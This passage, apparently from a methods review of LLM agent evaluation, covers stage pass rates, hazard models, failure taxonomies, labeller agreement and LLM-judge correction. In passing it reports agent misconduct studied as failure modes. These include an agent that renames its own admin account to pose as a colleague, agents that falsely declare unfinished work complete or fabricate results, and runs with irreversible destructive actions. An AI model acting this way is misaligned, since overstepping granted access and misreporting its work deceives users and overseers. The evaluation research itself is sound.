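The most direct remedy is to compare two models only on stages that both reach in the same task, giving each task equal weight. This removes differences in the mix of tasks, but it assumes that both runs start the stage from equally good work, which passing the earlier tests does not guarantee. If two agents pass stage 3, one with well-organised code and the other with code that barely works, stage 4 will be harder for the second. The comparison then measures earlier design choices as well as skill at stage 4.

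Matching also discards the tasks on which only one model reaches the stage being compared, and the models may differ most on those tasks. In the second invented case, it would drop at least 30 of the 40 hard tasks on which B reaches the last stage. The result would compare the models only on tasks that A can nearly finish.

Comparing more models leaves fewer tasks that they all share. *Failure as a Process* compared 21 combinations of model and harness on tasks from Terminal-Bench and kept only tasks with runs from all 21, which reduced 240 tasks to 89. Most of the missing runs had ended abnormally because of the infrastructure or harness rather than the model's ability, but such failures may still be more common on long or demanding tasks. Evaluators can keep more tasks by comparing models in pairs, but each pair then has its own set of tasks, so the results may not form a consistent ranking.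 For example, A could beat B and B could beat C, while C beats A.

### Starting from correct work

Evaluators can eliminate the selection of runs by starting every model at every stage from a correct intermediate state. Shen and colleagues did this with reference solutions, as did Deng and colleagues. Scores rose sharply in both studies, and the ranking of models changed in Shen and colleagues' study. The comparison is fair only if the reference solutions suit all models equally well. None of the models wrote this code, but its style may be closer to what one of them would have written.

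The method cannot measure how well an agent builds on its own decisions. An agent that designs its code with later changes in mind gets no credit, because the evaluator replaces that code before the agent has to make those changes. The method also requires a reference solution for every stage and an environment that evaluators can restore exactly. Both are much easier to provide for a code repository than for a live website.

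*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a much simpler task to separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of length. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers. At every turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the addition is right, even if the previous total was wrong.

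The researchers wrote the earlier turns themselves and chose what share of them contained errors. If accuracy drops between turn 1 and turn 100 with an error-free history, the cause must be length, and any further drop as the share of errors rises must be due to the errors. Models that didn't reason before answering showed both effects. The largest were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history but still did worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

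This experiment tests only whether seeing past mistakes leads a model to make more of them. It doesn't test the effect of building on broken work, because adding a number to a wrong total is as easy as adding it to a right one. When an agent writes software, an earlier mistake can make the next stage harder. Broken work may matter more than seeing past mistakes for current agents, because they generally reason before acting. However, Sinha and colleagues also report signs that seeing past mistakes leads to more of them in three more realistic agent benchmarks.

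### Supplying the plan

Evaluators can also give every agent a correct plan instead of correct work, and measure how well the agent carries it out. Aghzal, Stein and Yao did this for 104 tasks on live websites in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026). Experts had already marked the essential intermediate points of each task. A language model turned these points into plans with an average of about three subgoals, and the researchers corrected the plans by hand.

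With these plans, GPT-5 nano completed every subgoal in 38.5% of tasks and achieved the overall aim in 36.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 17.3%. All three are small models from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current frontier agents. They show that a good plan is not enough, and that models with the same plan can differ considerably in execution. GPT-5 nano also judged the results of all three models, including its own, which may have affected the comparison.

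The method assumes that one plan is equally good for every agent, and it cannot measure how well an agent plans or revises a plan. In another experiment, Aghzal and colleagues let agents revise their own plans after exploring the website. For plans written in ordinary language, the share of steps that matched the human plan fell from 70.6% to 65.0%, yet the agents completed more subgoals and tasks. Holding an agent to a human plan could therefore understate what it can do.

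A fixed plan also leaves much of the selection problem unsolved. Agents must complete the early subgoals before they reach the later ones, so different models will still reach the last subgoal on different tasks.

### Hazard models and runs that hit a limit

A regression can use runs that matching would discard. The hazard at a stage is the chance that a run fails there after passing every earlier stage, so hₖ = 1 − cₖ. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, fitted a hazard model to 84,540 runs by eight language models. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run, or wait for a larger reward at the end. Taking the small reward counted as a failure. Their model is

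log(hᵢ(t) / (1 − hᵢ(t))) = αₜ + Xᵢβ

where hᵢ(t) is the hazard for run i at step t. The term αₜ sets a baseline for each step, Xᵢ lists features of the run, such as the language model and its instructions, and β gives the effect of each feature. For example, telling an agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of failing at a given step by 8.65.

All of these runs attempted the same task, so the formula has no term for task difficulty. Extending it to a benchmark with many tasks would give

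log(hₖ / (1 − hₖ)) = αₖ + γ(task) + β(model)

In the second invented case, the analysis can compare the models within each level of difficulty instead of within each task. Averaging the results by the standard Mantel–Haenszel method gives B odds of passing the last stage that are about 1.7 times A's. If the analysis ignores difficulty, B's odds are about a third lower than A's.

This formula assumes that a model's advantage, measured in log-odds, is the same at every stage and on every task. The results of Bogdanov and colleagues show how this assumption can fail. Some models had a steady, low risk of failure, some failed mostly in the first steps, and others had one peak of failures early and another late. A single number per model would hide these differences. Estimating a separate effect for each model at each stage would reveal them, but requires many more runs.

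The regression also has to estimate how a model would perform on tasks where it never reaches the stage. This estimate depends on the formula and other models' results, so it is only as reliable as the assumption of a constant advantage. Because the data for each run end at its first failure, a hazard model cannot measure how well agents work after failing a stage.

Hazard models can also handle censored runs, which end before their outcome is known. This matters because limits on run length vary between agents. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) gives limits of 40 iterations for the coding agent RepairAgent and 100 for OpenHands, another coding agent. A censored run is included in the denominator for every stage it completed, but not for later stages.

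Suppose that 90 of 100 runs pass stage 1. A limit then stops 20 of them during stage 2, and 35 of the remaining 70 pass stage 2. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies each stage's pass rate among the runs still under observation, which gives an on-track rate of 0.90 × 0.50, or 45%. Counting the 20 stopped runs as failures gives 35%.

The higher figure is right only if the stopped runs would have passed as often as the others. That is reasonable to assume if a server crashed, but not if the limit mostly stops agents that are stuck in loops. If the limit is part of the task, like a deadline or a budget, reaching it is a failure and 35% is the right figure. In Bogdanov and colleagues' experiment, there is little doubt about how to count the censored runs, because they waited for all 20 steps and so succeeded. In Multi-step SWE, the way timeouts are counted would make little difference for most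 models but could matter for Qwen 3.8 Max, which often ran out of time.

### Where agents fail when they control robots

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compares eight coding agents that control simulated robots. Of the 456 hard tasks in the core set, 427 have a graph of stages, such as opening a fridge, putting a tomato inside and closing the fridge. In the Standard setting, the agent has only the robot's sensors and usually cannot restart. In the Privileged setting, it can read the exact state of the simulation and restart any number of times. GPT-6 Astra solved 33.6% of the Standard tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25.0% and Gemini 4 Argon solved 24.1%. The other five agents solved between 2.4% and 10.1%. These results are for a model and harness together, and changing the harness can alter them. The choice of tasks may also have affected the ranking, because the core set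 leaves out tasks solved by GPT-6 Luna, which is in the same family as GPT-6 Astra.

A separate coding agent read each failed attempt and assigned it to at most one stage. It chose the stage where an irreversible event happened, such as the robot falling over, or otherwise the stage of the earliest uncorrected mistake. An attempt "reaches" a stage if it meets the stage's condition or fails there. This is broader than the definition used for the conditional pass rate, which requires a run to have passed every earlier stage. Under the broader definition, an agent that drops the tomato before opening the fridge has reached the tomato stage and failed it.

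Agents failed 66% of the stages they reached that change a material, such as wiping, 45% of those that move the robot's body, such as walking, and 20% of those that operate a mechanism, such as opening a door. These rates pool all agents and both settings. Wang, Wang and colleagues warn that most categories occur mainly with particular robots and groups of tasks, so the category itself may not cause the failures.

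The researchers controlled for selection more carefully when they compared the two settings. Failure rates were 24 to 46 percentage points higher in the Standard setting for types of stage that need precision, such as assembling parts, and 1 to 20 points higher for types that need less. Since attempts in the two settings may reach different stages, the researchers repeated the analysis using only stages that the same agent reached on the same task in both. The average increases were then 25 points for precise stages and 15 for the rest, a difference that was still statistically significant. This check supports the comparison between settings, but it does not ensure that different agents are compared on the same stages.

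Different agents often failed at the same stage. For each task, the researchers took every pair of failed attempts by different agents and calculated the share that failed at the same stage. Among the three strongest agents, the average was 56%, compared with 31% expected by chance. The chance figure accounts for the tendency to fail early, since it uses the positions of failures on other tasks. In one task, an agent must catch a ball in a cup, throw it up and catch it again. All eight agents failed, seven of them at the second catch. This agreement suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the stage itself, which is a good reason to compare agents on the same task.

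The weaker agents also failed more often at a basic step, making contact in stages that require the robot to touch something. The five weaker agents failed before contact in 9.1% to 18.5% of the contact stages they reached, compared with 2.7% to 3.7% for the three strongest. Selection could have shifted this gap in either direction. The weaker agents' failure rates look too low if they reach later stages only on easy tasks, but too high if contact failures are concentrated at the start of a task, because a larger share of the stages they reach are early ones. Comparing the agents on the same contact stages would show how much of the gap remains.

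Each agent attempted each test only once, so some of these failures were due to chance. In a later run, GPT-6 Astra repeated the tests with the success signal hidden and no other change. It solved 19% of the 91 tests it had failed at precise stages and 14% of the 97 it had failed at less precise ones, or about one in six overall. It is also unclear how often an agent that fails a test twice would fail at the same stage both times. If that happened in only 60% of cases, the 56% agreement between agents would be close to the maximum.

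### Whether errors carry forward in Multi-step SWE

Agents in Multi-step SWE passed 70.2% of stages that followed a passed stage and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Errors that carry forward would produce such a gap, but so would differences between tasks and models. In an invented example where a failure has no effect on the next stage, the model has a 77% chance of passing each stage in three of every eight model-task pairings, and a 5% chance in the other five. Pooling these results gives a pass rate of 70% after a pass and 14% after a failure, almost exactly the published figures.

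The real gap probably has both causes. Most of the benchmark's verifiers retest behaviour from earlier stages, so an agent that inherits a broken feature usually has to repair it to pass. In FeatureArc, a large gap remained when the comparison covered only agents attempting the same stage. In Shen and colleagues' study, models that started from a reference solution passed more than half of the stages they had failed or never reached, although they would have passed some of these on a second attempt anyway. The rest were too hard for the models even with correct work to build on.

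Evaluators could run a first test on existing results by calculating the gap separately for each family of tasks. The optimisation tasks are the useful comparison, because most of their failed stages left correct but slow code. If the gap is as large there as elsewhere, differences between tasks and models probably explain most of it. The test is imperfect because later functions sometimes depend on earlier ones. In a task on the cryptography library BoringSSL, for example, a later function uses the cipher the agent was meant to speed up in the first stage.

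A new experiment would be more decisive. Zeng and colleagues propose starting each stage from the reference solution, which their benchmark already has for every stage. Evaluators could make two copies of each run that fails a stage, leaving the faulty work in one and replacing it with the reference solution in the other. The same model would then attempt the next stage several times from each copy. If differences between tasks and models explain the gap, the model should pass about 14% of the time from both copies. If inherited errors explain it, the model should pass close to 70% of the time from the copy with the reference solution. Evaluators would also need to copy and test runs that passed the stage in the same way, because working on unfamiliar code may lower the pass rate and make inherited errors look less important than they are.

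## Labelling what went wrong in a failed run

Stage results show where a run failed but not why. In the invented example, model A fails 40 times at the first stage. It might have misread the task, called a tool that does not exist or lost its connection to a server, and each of these problems would need a different fix. To tell them apart, evaluators read the trajectories and label the failures. The resulting figures depend heavily on which event in a run gets the label and who assigns it.

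### Symptom, first mistake, root error and decisive step

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company. The agent has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository is, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, the agent renames its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up in the directory. It then sends the question to a different colleague, in a message addressed to Alex, and waits. It reports that it is still waiting for 81 turns, and the run ends with nothing copied.

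The symptom is the fault that makes the failure visible, in this case the waiting. The first mistake is the earliest step that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. Here it is the renaming, which nothing in the task called for. The root error is the one that starts the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues place it at the renaming too, because the agent chose that over searching for Alex. But the agent could still have found Alex afterwards, so the failure arguably began with the message to the wrong colleague.

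The decisive step (papers on this subject usually call a turn a step) is the turn whose correction would have saved the run. The message to the wrong person is a good candidate, because the agent would probably have got an answer from the right person. Correcting the renaming would have helped only if the agent had then written to the right person. Evaluators could check whether it would have by correcting the renaming and rerunning the agent from there.

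Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, define this idea formally. They look for the smallest set of turns S for which some correction gives

f(τ with the turns in S corrected) = o*

Here τ is the trajectory, o* is the expected output, and f gives the final output after the later turns adapt to the correction. The set may contain several turns, since two independent errors can each cause a run to fail on its own. Wang, Wen and colleagues found a second, causally independent fault in 34 of the 95 failed runs they studied.

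The definition doesn't specify how well the agent performs after the correction. If every later turn goes perfectly, correcting almost any early error would save the run. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) therefore exclude errors that the agent later repaired. They found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, with one decisive error per run. Agents later repaired 205 of the other 331, and another 22 had no effect.

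The same problem appears in Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, in which people marked the decisive step. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agents recovered from the marked error by reading a file instead of browsing the web. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path.

Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to re-annotate 88 Who&When runs to find the root error in each. The root error matched the step that humans had marked as decisive in 40 runs. It came earlier in 37, by a median of three turns, usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption that the marked step acted on. It came later in the other 11, mostly because the agents had repaired the marked error. The median root error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom typically appeared after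 another 67% of the run. Nobody has yet measured how well the model's annotations agree with those of human labellers, so some of the differences may be labelling errors.

### How evaluators make and count categories

Evaluators can derive failure categories from the runs they read or choose them in advance. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, took the first approach. They read more than 150 runs by five multi-agent systems, wrote notes on each failure and grouped the notes until further runs added nothing new. This produced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three categories, which they then used to label more than 200 runs by seven systems.

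| MAST category | Share of labels | Two commonest modes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8% | Repeating a step (17.1%); disobeying the task specification (11.0%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 36.9% | Acting against one's own reasoning (14.0%); not asking for clarification (11.7%) |
| Task verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early (7.8%); missing or incomplete verification (6.8%) |

When three people labelled five runs using an early draft of the failure modes, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.24. After they rewrote, merged and split modes, kappa was 0.92 on five new runs and 0.84 on five more. An earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 modes in four categories.

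A taxonomy based on one kind of system may not suit another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep their own private context. Three MAST failure modes cannot arise there because they require a shared process. One of these is repeating a step, the most common mode in MAST, so its absence from such a system would not indicate better performance. MAST has still been used beyond its original systems. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) later applied it to ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations.

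A fixed list of failure categories makes it easier to compare new results with old ones. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 88 categories in ten families, compiled from the literature and an initial reading of failed runs. Only 0.7% of mistakes fitted none of the 88, and ten categories never occurred in the data. Barke and colleagues drew nine categories from runs in three settings, then fixed the definitions and applied them to 45 runs from elsewhere.

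Category names can also imply a cause. Cemri and colleagues list repeated steps under specification issues because they blame rigid system design, while Rahman and colleagues list repeated actions under faulty actions. An agent stuck in a loop therefore counts as a design problem in one study and an execution problem in the other.

The number of labels per run also matters. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in 44 runs by one multi-agent system, but gave each run a single label, for the first failure from which it did not recover. MAST allows several labels per run, and Rahman and colleagues label every mistake. Suppose model A misreads the task in 40 of its 55 failed runs. In 30 of those 40, it also declares unfinished work complete, and in the other 15 failed runs, declaring unfinished work complete is its only fault. Labelling both faults gives 40 misreadings and 45 false claims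 of completion, while labelling only the misreading in the 30 runs with both gives 40 and 15.

| Labelling rule (invented, the same 55 failed runs) | Misread the task | Declared unfinished work complete |
|---|---|---|
| One label per run, for the root error | 40 (73%) | 15 (27%) |
| One label per run, for the symptom | 10 (18%) | 45 (82%) |
| A label for each type of fault present | 40 (47%) | 45 (53%) |

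The agent behaves identically in all three rows. A developer who saw only the second row would probably add a final check, although most of these runs had gone wrong long before the agent finished.

### Tracing a symptom to its source by rule

In a narrow enough setting, a program can trace a symptom back without any human or LLM judgement. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, test single tool calls for which they know the correct tool, arguments and result. They disturb each call in a controlled way, for example by obscuring a tool's name or returning corrupted data. They divide a call into five stages:

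1. choosing a tool
2. understanding its name, description and input format
3. filling in the arguments
4. interpreting the tool's output or error messages
5. completing the task.

The fifth stage is the overall result, so the program looks for the source of a failure in the other four. It first checks, in this order, whether there is a call, whether its format is valid, whether the tool exists and is the right one, whether the required arguments are present and correct, and whether the call succeeded. The result of these checks is the observed label.

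The program then consults two lists for that type of disturbance. The first contains failures the disturbance should cause directly, and the second contains later faults that may follow from them. If the observed label is on the second list, the program works back to the earliest stage that could have produced it and records that stage as the primary source. For example, an obscure tool name may lead a model to choose the wrong tool and then supply arguments that suit that tool. The observed label is "incorrect argument", but the primary label is "wrong tool". If the source is on neither list, the program flags it because the disturbance may have had unintended effects.

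The cascade rate is the share of failures whose observed and primary labels differ:

CR = (1/|F|) × Σ 1[observed label ≠ primary label]

where F is the set of failed calls and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If 100 calls fail and backtracking changes the label of 25, the cascade rate is 25%.

This procedure always gives the same label to the same call, which no LLM judge can guarantee. But the lists depend on the designers' assumptions about which faults cause which, and a wrong assumption produces the same wrong label every time. The cascade rate also depends on the order of the checks. A program that checks the tool before the arguments catches many wrong tools immediately, which leaves fewer labels for backtracking to change. The method would be hard to extend to long runs, which have many acceptable routes and where nobody has listed the possible consequences of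 each error.

### Which mistakes start a failure

Rahman and colleagues studied longer runs, using human labellers to find the mistakes and an LLM judge to classify them. They collected 2,518 runs: 1,851 of terminal tasks, 565 of software repairs and 102 of biological data analysis. They released a selection of these as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

A turn counts as a mistake if the agent commits to something that changes the state of the work, if this is wrong on the evidence available at the time, and if it leads away from the paths that could solve the task. The agent can still recover, and 30.5% of the 1,122 runs with a first mistake ended in success. Agents recovered in 72% of these runs in software repair but only 19% on terminal tasks, probably because failing tests and error messages helped them in software repair. Rahman and colleagues describe the recovery figures as directional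 because they rest on smaller samples than the main results.

Another 588 runs, 43% of all failures, had no single identifiable first mistake. If a labelling scheme required one for every failure, labellers would often have to invent it.

The judge marked each of the 6,967 mistakes in the terminal and software runs as either a root error or a consequence of an earlier one. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

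| Family of mistake | Share of all mistakes | Share of the family that are root errors | Share of all root errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1% | 35% | 35% |
| Planning | 24.0% | 46% | 24% |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% | 16% |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% | 11% |
| Six other families | 13.2% | 45% | 13% |

Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, are by far the largest family of errors, and about two-thirds of them are symptoms. Rahman and colleagues conclude that failures start with reasoning and planning, and these two families do make up 46% of first mistakes, compared with 24% for actions. However, a run can contain several root errors, and actions are still the largest family among all root errors. The largest single category is a flawed overall strategy, which belongs to the planning family.

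Mistakes also cluster. In software repair, 3.0% of turns that followed a correct turn were wrong, compared with 40.4% of turns that followed a wrong one. On terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A turn was therefore about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong when the previous turn was wrong. As in Multi-step SWE, some of this clustering must come from differences between tasks and agents.

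Early errors cause later ones, so the share of mistakes that are root errors falls from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Evaluators who read only the end of a failed run will therefore mostly find mistakes caused by earlier errors, or no mistakes at all, since the final turn looked correct in about 84% of failed runs.

These results do not show whether models fail in different ways. The runs came from several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but Rahman and colleagues do not break down the types of mistake by model. They compare four harnesses and find the same general pattern in each. They attribute the remaining differences to the tasks, but the harnesses ran on different tasks, so the harness may also have contributed.

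### How far labellers agree

Human labellers generally agree well, but less on long runs. The table gives Cohen's kappa, except for Qi and colleagues' figures, which are Fleiss's kappa.

| Study | Labellers | What they labelled | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | People | Which of the MAST modes are present | 0.88 |
| Barke and colleagues | People | The first unrecoverable failure | 0.89 |
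| Qi and colleagues | People | The decisive step in customer service | 0.91 |
| Qi and colleagues | People | The decisive step in programming | 0.67 |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Whether a run contains a mistake | 0.77 |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Which turn is the first mistake | 0.73 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Two LLM judges | Root error or consequence | 0.64 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Two LLM judges | Family of mistake | 0.66 |
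| Rahman and colleagues | Two LLM judges | Exact category | 0.30 |

In the study by Qi and colleagues, the programming runs averaged about 120 turns and the customer-service runs about 29. The two highest figures from the other studies come from only 15 runs (Cemri and colleagues) and 30 runs (Barke and colleagues). In TRAVERSE, people labelling the science runs could see suggestions from an LLM judge, which may have made them agree more often.

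The two LLM judges used by Rahman and colleagues agreed much better on families (kappa 0.66) than on exact categories (kappa 0.30). Kappa is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. If both judges used the ten families in the proportions given above, they would agree by chance on about 28% of mistakes, and a kappa of 0.66 would mean they agreed on roughly three-quarters. With dozens of categories, chance agreement is only a few per cent, so a kappa of 0.30 implies agreement on about a third.

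A table of the larger families is therefore reasonable, but a table of all 78 observed categories would largely reflect the choice of judge. Rahman and colleagues draw their conclusions from the families. Counts for the small families still need care. Verification faults make up only 182 of the 6,967 mistakes, compared with 3,144 faulty actions. If a judge mislabelled just 2% of the faulty actions as verification faults, the smaller family would grow by 63, or about a third. Counts of rare events also vary with the judge. Different judges found an irreversible, destructive action in between 3 and 14 of the successful runs in TRAVERSE.

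LLM judges find it harder to locate a mistake than to classify one that people have already found. Of six models, the best located the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. GPT-5.5 came within three turns of it in 48.7% of the software runs. The best judge was exactly right in 63.2% of the science runs, which were much shorter. These judges are older than the models in Multi-step SWE, so current ones may do better. Scout, a small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on human labels, located mistakes better than the larger judges.

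The judges also made different kinds of errors. In software repair, GPT-5.5 detected 82.0% of the failed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 detected only 31.7% of the failed runs. Barke and colleagues found a similar bias in how their judge categorized failures. Without extra evidence, it used "failure to follow instructions or the plan" as a catch-all for other failures.

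### Correcting a judge with hand-labelled runs

Two figures describe a judge's errors on a given type of failure. Precision is the share of its labels that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. Together they give an estimate of the true number of cases:

true cases = labels assigned × precision / recall

Cemri and colleagues' LLM judge had a precision of 0.833 and a recall of 0.77. For every 100 labels it assigns, there should be about 108 real cases, so its false labels and missed cases nearly cancel out in the total count. But the test used only five runs. The published figures match a judge that assigned 12 labels, 10 of them correct, when 13 were present. With those counts, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 50% to 92%.

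A judge may make different errors on different models, which is a bigger problem for comparisons. Suppose models A and B each have 55 failures, 20 of which involve a fabricated result. The judge finds 18 of A's cases and 12 of B's, with no false alarms. Fabrication then appears in 33% of A's failures and 22% of B's, although the true figure is 36% for both. Correcting both counts with the average recall of 75% widens the gap, giving 24 cases for A and 16 for B. Correcting each count with the judge's recall on that model, 90% for A and 60% for B, gives 20 for both.

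Such differences can easily arise. A judge has less evidence when an agent's reasoning is hidden, as it is in TRAVERSE for runs with the OpenHands harness. Long runs are harder to judge than short ones. A judge may also favour a related model, which is a concern for the Embodied First Exam because a model related to one of those compared produced most of the labels.

Evaluators can measure the judge's errors by having people label a random sample of failed runs from each model without seeing the model's name or the judge's verdict. The sample has to include runs in which the judge found nothing, or evaluators can't tell what it missed. The sample also has to be fairly large. If people find 20 fabrications in B's sample and the judge found 12 of them, the 95% interval for the judge's recall is about 39% to 78%.

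Hand-labelling is slow but sometimes feasible. Barke and colleagues needed 62.5 hours to label 170 runs, or about 22 minutes per run. At that rate, one person could label all 110 failures of models A and B in about 40 hours, which would make both the judge and the correction unnecessary. For benchmarks with thousands of runs, it is more practical to use a judge and hand-label a sample for each model. The correction adjusts the judge's counts to agree with the human labels, so any mistakes in those labels remain.

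### Faults outside the agent

Some runs fail because of something no agent did. Wang, Wen and colleagues noticed this while annotating Who&When, whose hand-crafted runs use a coordinating agent to direct several others. In many of these runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinator, which stopped the agents. The harness then printed a final answer that none of them had produced.

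A text search of the whole collection found this crash in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs and in none of the 126 automatically generated ones. The harness printed such an answer in 25 of the 26, and in 21 of those, the human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator. This finding doesn't depend on an LLM's judgement, since the error message is in the trajectory.

A taxonomy needs a separate category for infrastructure faults, or labellers must assign them to an agent. MAST has no such category. The list used by Rahman and colleagues puts content filters in a category within the family "tools and environment", but that category never occurred in their data. The family also includes agents' own errors, such as assuming the wrong software version. Their judges agree well only on families, so the figures cannot reliably distinguish a broken tool from an agent's wrong assumption about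 a working one.

Barke and colleagues have separate categories for blocks by safety policies or access restrictions and for system failures. Blocks account for 20.5% of their 44 runs from the hand-crafted part of Who&When, less than half the share of crashes that Wang, Wen and colleagues found there. This is probably because Barke and colleagues label only the first unrecoverable failure. In one of their runs, the coordinator planned as if it had downloaded a document when it had not, and a content filter blocked the run at turn 51. The human label was "invention of new information", but their automated method selected the block.

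Evaluators should record how a run ended separately from the agent's root error, instead of using one label for both. Harnesses can do much of this automatically by logging rejected requests, timeouts and lost connections.

Evaluators can record these faults separately, but as with runs that hit a limit, leaving out the affected runs is fair only if they would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest. That may not be true, because a content filter may have reacted to text the model wrote, and an agent in trouble may keep working for longer and so have more chances to meet a fault.

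## Comparing the mix of failures across models

Evaluators can count labelled failures in two ways. Failure share is the percentage of a model's failures that are of a given type. Failure incidence is the percentage of all the model's runs that show that type. If each failed run has one label,

failure incidence = failure share × failure rate

Suppose the developers of model A from the invented example release a new version that misreads the task far less often, and all the runs that no longer fail for that reason succeed.

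| Failures in 100 runs (invented) | Misread the task | Declared unfinished work complete | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 (73% of failures) | 15 (27%) | 55 |
| New version of A | 5 (25%) | 15 (75%) | 20 |

The share of false claims of completion rises from 27% to 75%, although the new version makes the same number of them as the old one. Shares must sum to 100%, so when one falls, at least one other must rise. Someone who saw only the percentages might conclude that the new version had become overconfident.

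Shares help an engineer work out what probably went wrong in a failed run. Incidence is better for comparing models because it measures how often a user will meet each problem. It also sets an upper limit on how much a repair can help, since preventing all 15 false claims could raise the solve rate by at most 15 points.

*Agentic Performance at the Edge* (2026) compares agents built on the Qwen, Phi and Mistral model families. Wrong answers make up 89% to 91% of Qwen's failures, and the paper infers that Qwen carries out tool calls reliably. On IT operations tasks, 64.9% of Phi's failures and 37.4% of Mistral's are runs that hit a tool error or ran out of steps. The inference about Qwen may be correct, but testing it also requires each model's failure rate. For example, a model that fails 80% of its tasks, with 10% of those failures being unfinished runs, leaves 8% of all tasks unfinished.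 A model that fails 20% of its tasks, with 37.4% of those failures being unfinished runs, leaves 7.5% unfinished.

### Splitting a gap in solve rates

If every run ends either in success or in exactly one type of failure, differences in incidence add up to the difference in solve rates:

solve rate of A − solve rate of B = Σⱼ (incidence of type j in B − incidence of type j in A)

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use outcomes that fit this formula in *AM-Bench*. They ran five models in four harnesses on tasks with unclear or missing information, for a total of 20,160 runs. They checked separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it obeyed the task's constraints, and counted a run as successful only if it did both. Compared with full instructions, unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered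 compliance by 73.0. Both problems reduce success, but a developer would respond to them differently.

### Omitted and repeated tool calls

The same arithmetic changes how to read the results from Guardian Agent Bench. Naik and colleagues tested six models in three harnesses on its 580 scenarios, and their LLM judge also sorted faulty sequences of tool calls into five types. Based on failure shares, they concluded that stronger models mostly omit required calls, while weaker ones choose the wrong tool or repeat a call that isn't working.

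The table converts the shares for one harness, LlamaIndex, into incidences. The failure rate is 100% minus the action score, which is the percentage of scenarios with correct tool calls. Results for the other two harnesses were similar.

| Model | Failure rate | Omitted calls, share of failures | Omitted calls, incidence | Wrong tool, incidence | Repeated calls, incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
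| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.2% | 45.8% | 8.3% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 20.2% | 52.1% | 10.5% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 22.2% | 57.2% | 12.7% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 24.1% | 39.6% | 9.5% | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.0% | 55.4% | 13.9% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.8% | 38.8% | 10.4% | 6.3% | 7.9% |

Gemini-3-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 omit required calls about equally often. Omissions make up a smaller share of DeepSeek's failures only because DeepSeek makes more errors of other kinds. Its action score is 6.6 points lower than Gemini's. Choosing the wrong tool accounts for about 3.6 points of that gap and repeating calls for 3.8, while DeepSeek's lower rate of invalid or missing parameters offsets 1.0 point.

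The part of the conclusion about weaker models therefore holds at least for repeated calls, which all three weaker models make more often than the three stronger ones. Wrong choices of tool are mainly a problem for DeepSeek. The part about stronger models does not hold as a statement about frequency, because Claude Opus 4.5 has the best action score and omits calls least often, while GPT-OSS-120B omits them most often. GPT-OSS-120B has a mix of failures like that of the stronger group but a lower action score. Its shares of each failure type are almost identical to those of GPT-5.2 Pro, from the same developer.

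The conversion assumes one label per failed sequence of calls, but the judge's instructions let it list several. If Gemini's failures averaged 1.1 labels and DeepSeek's 1.5, omitted calls would affect 11.6% of Gemini's scenarios and 15.6% of DeepSeek's, so the weaker model would omit calls in more scenarios. The result for repeated calls is less sensitive to this assumption, because Gemini would need nearly twice as many labels per failure as DeepSeek to cancel it. The action scores introduce a smaller inaccuracy because they weight six domains equally, although some have more scenarios than others.

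### Which runs belong in the denominator

Some failures are possible only in some runs. For example, an agent can ignore a tool's result only if it has called the tool. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 short tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model has probably memorised, so the answer shows whether the model used the result. The other 250 are controls, in which tools are available but the model should answer directly.

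A program and two LLM judges assign each response one label by majority vote. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the results depend on the denominator.

| Tasks in the denominator | How often Llama-3.1-8B ignored the tool's result |
|---|---|
| All tasks that require a tool | 30.4% |
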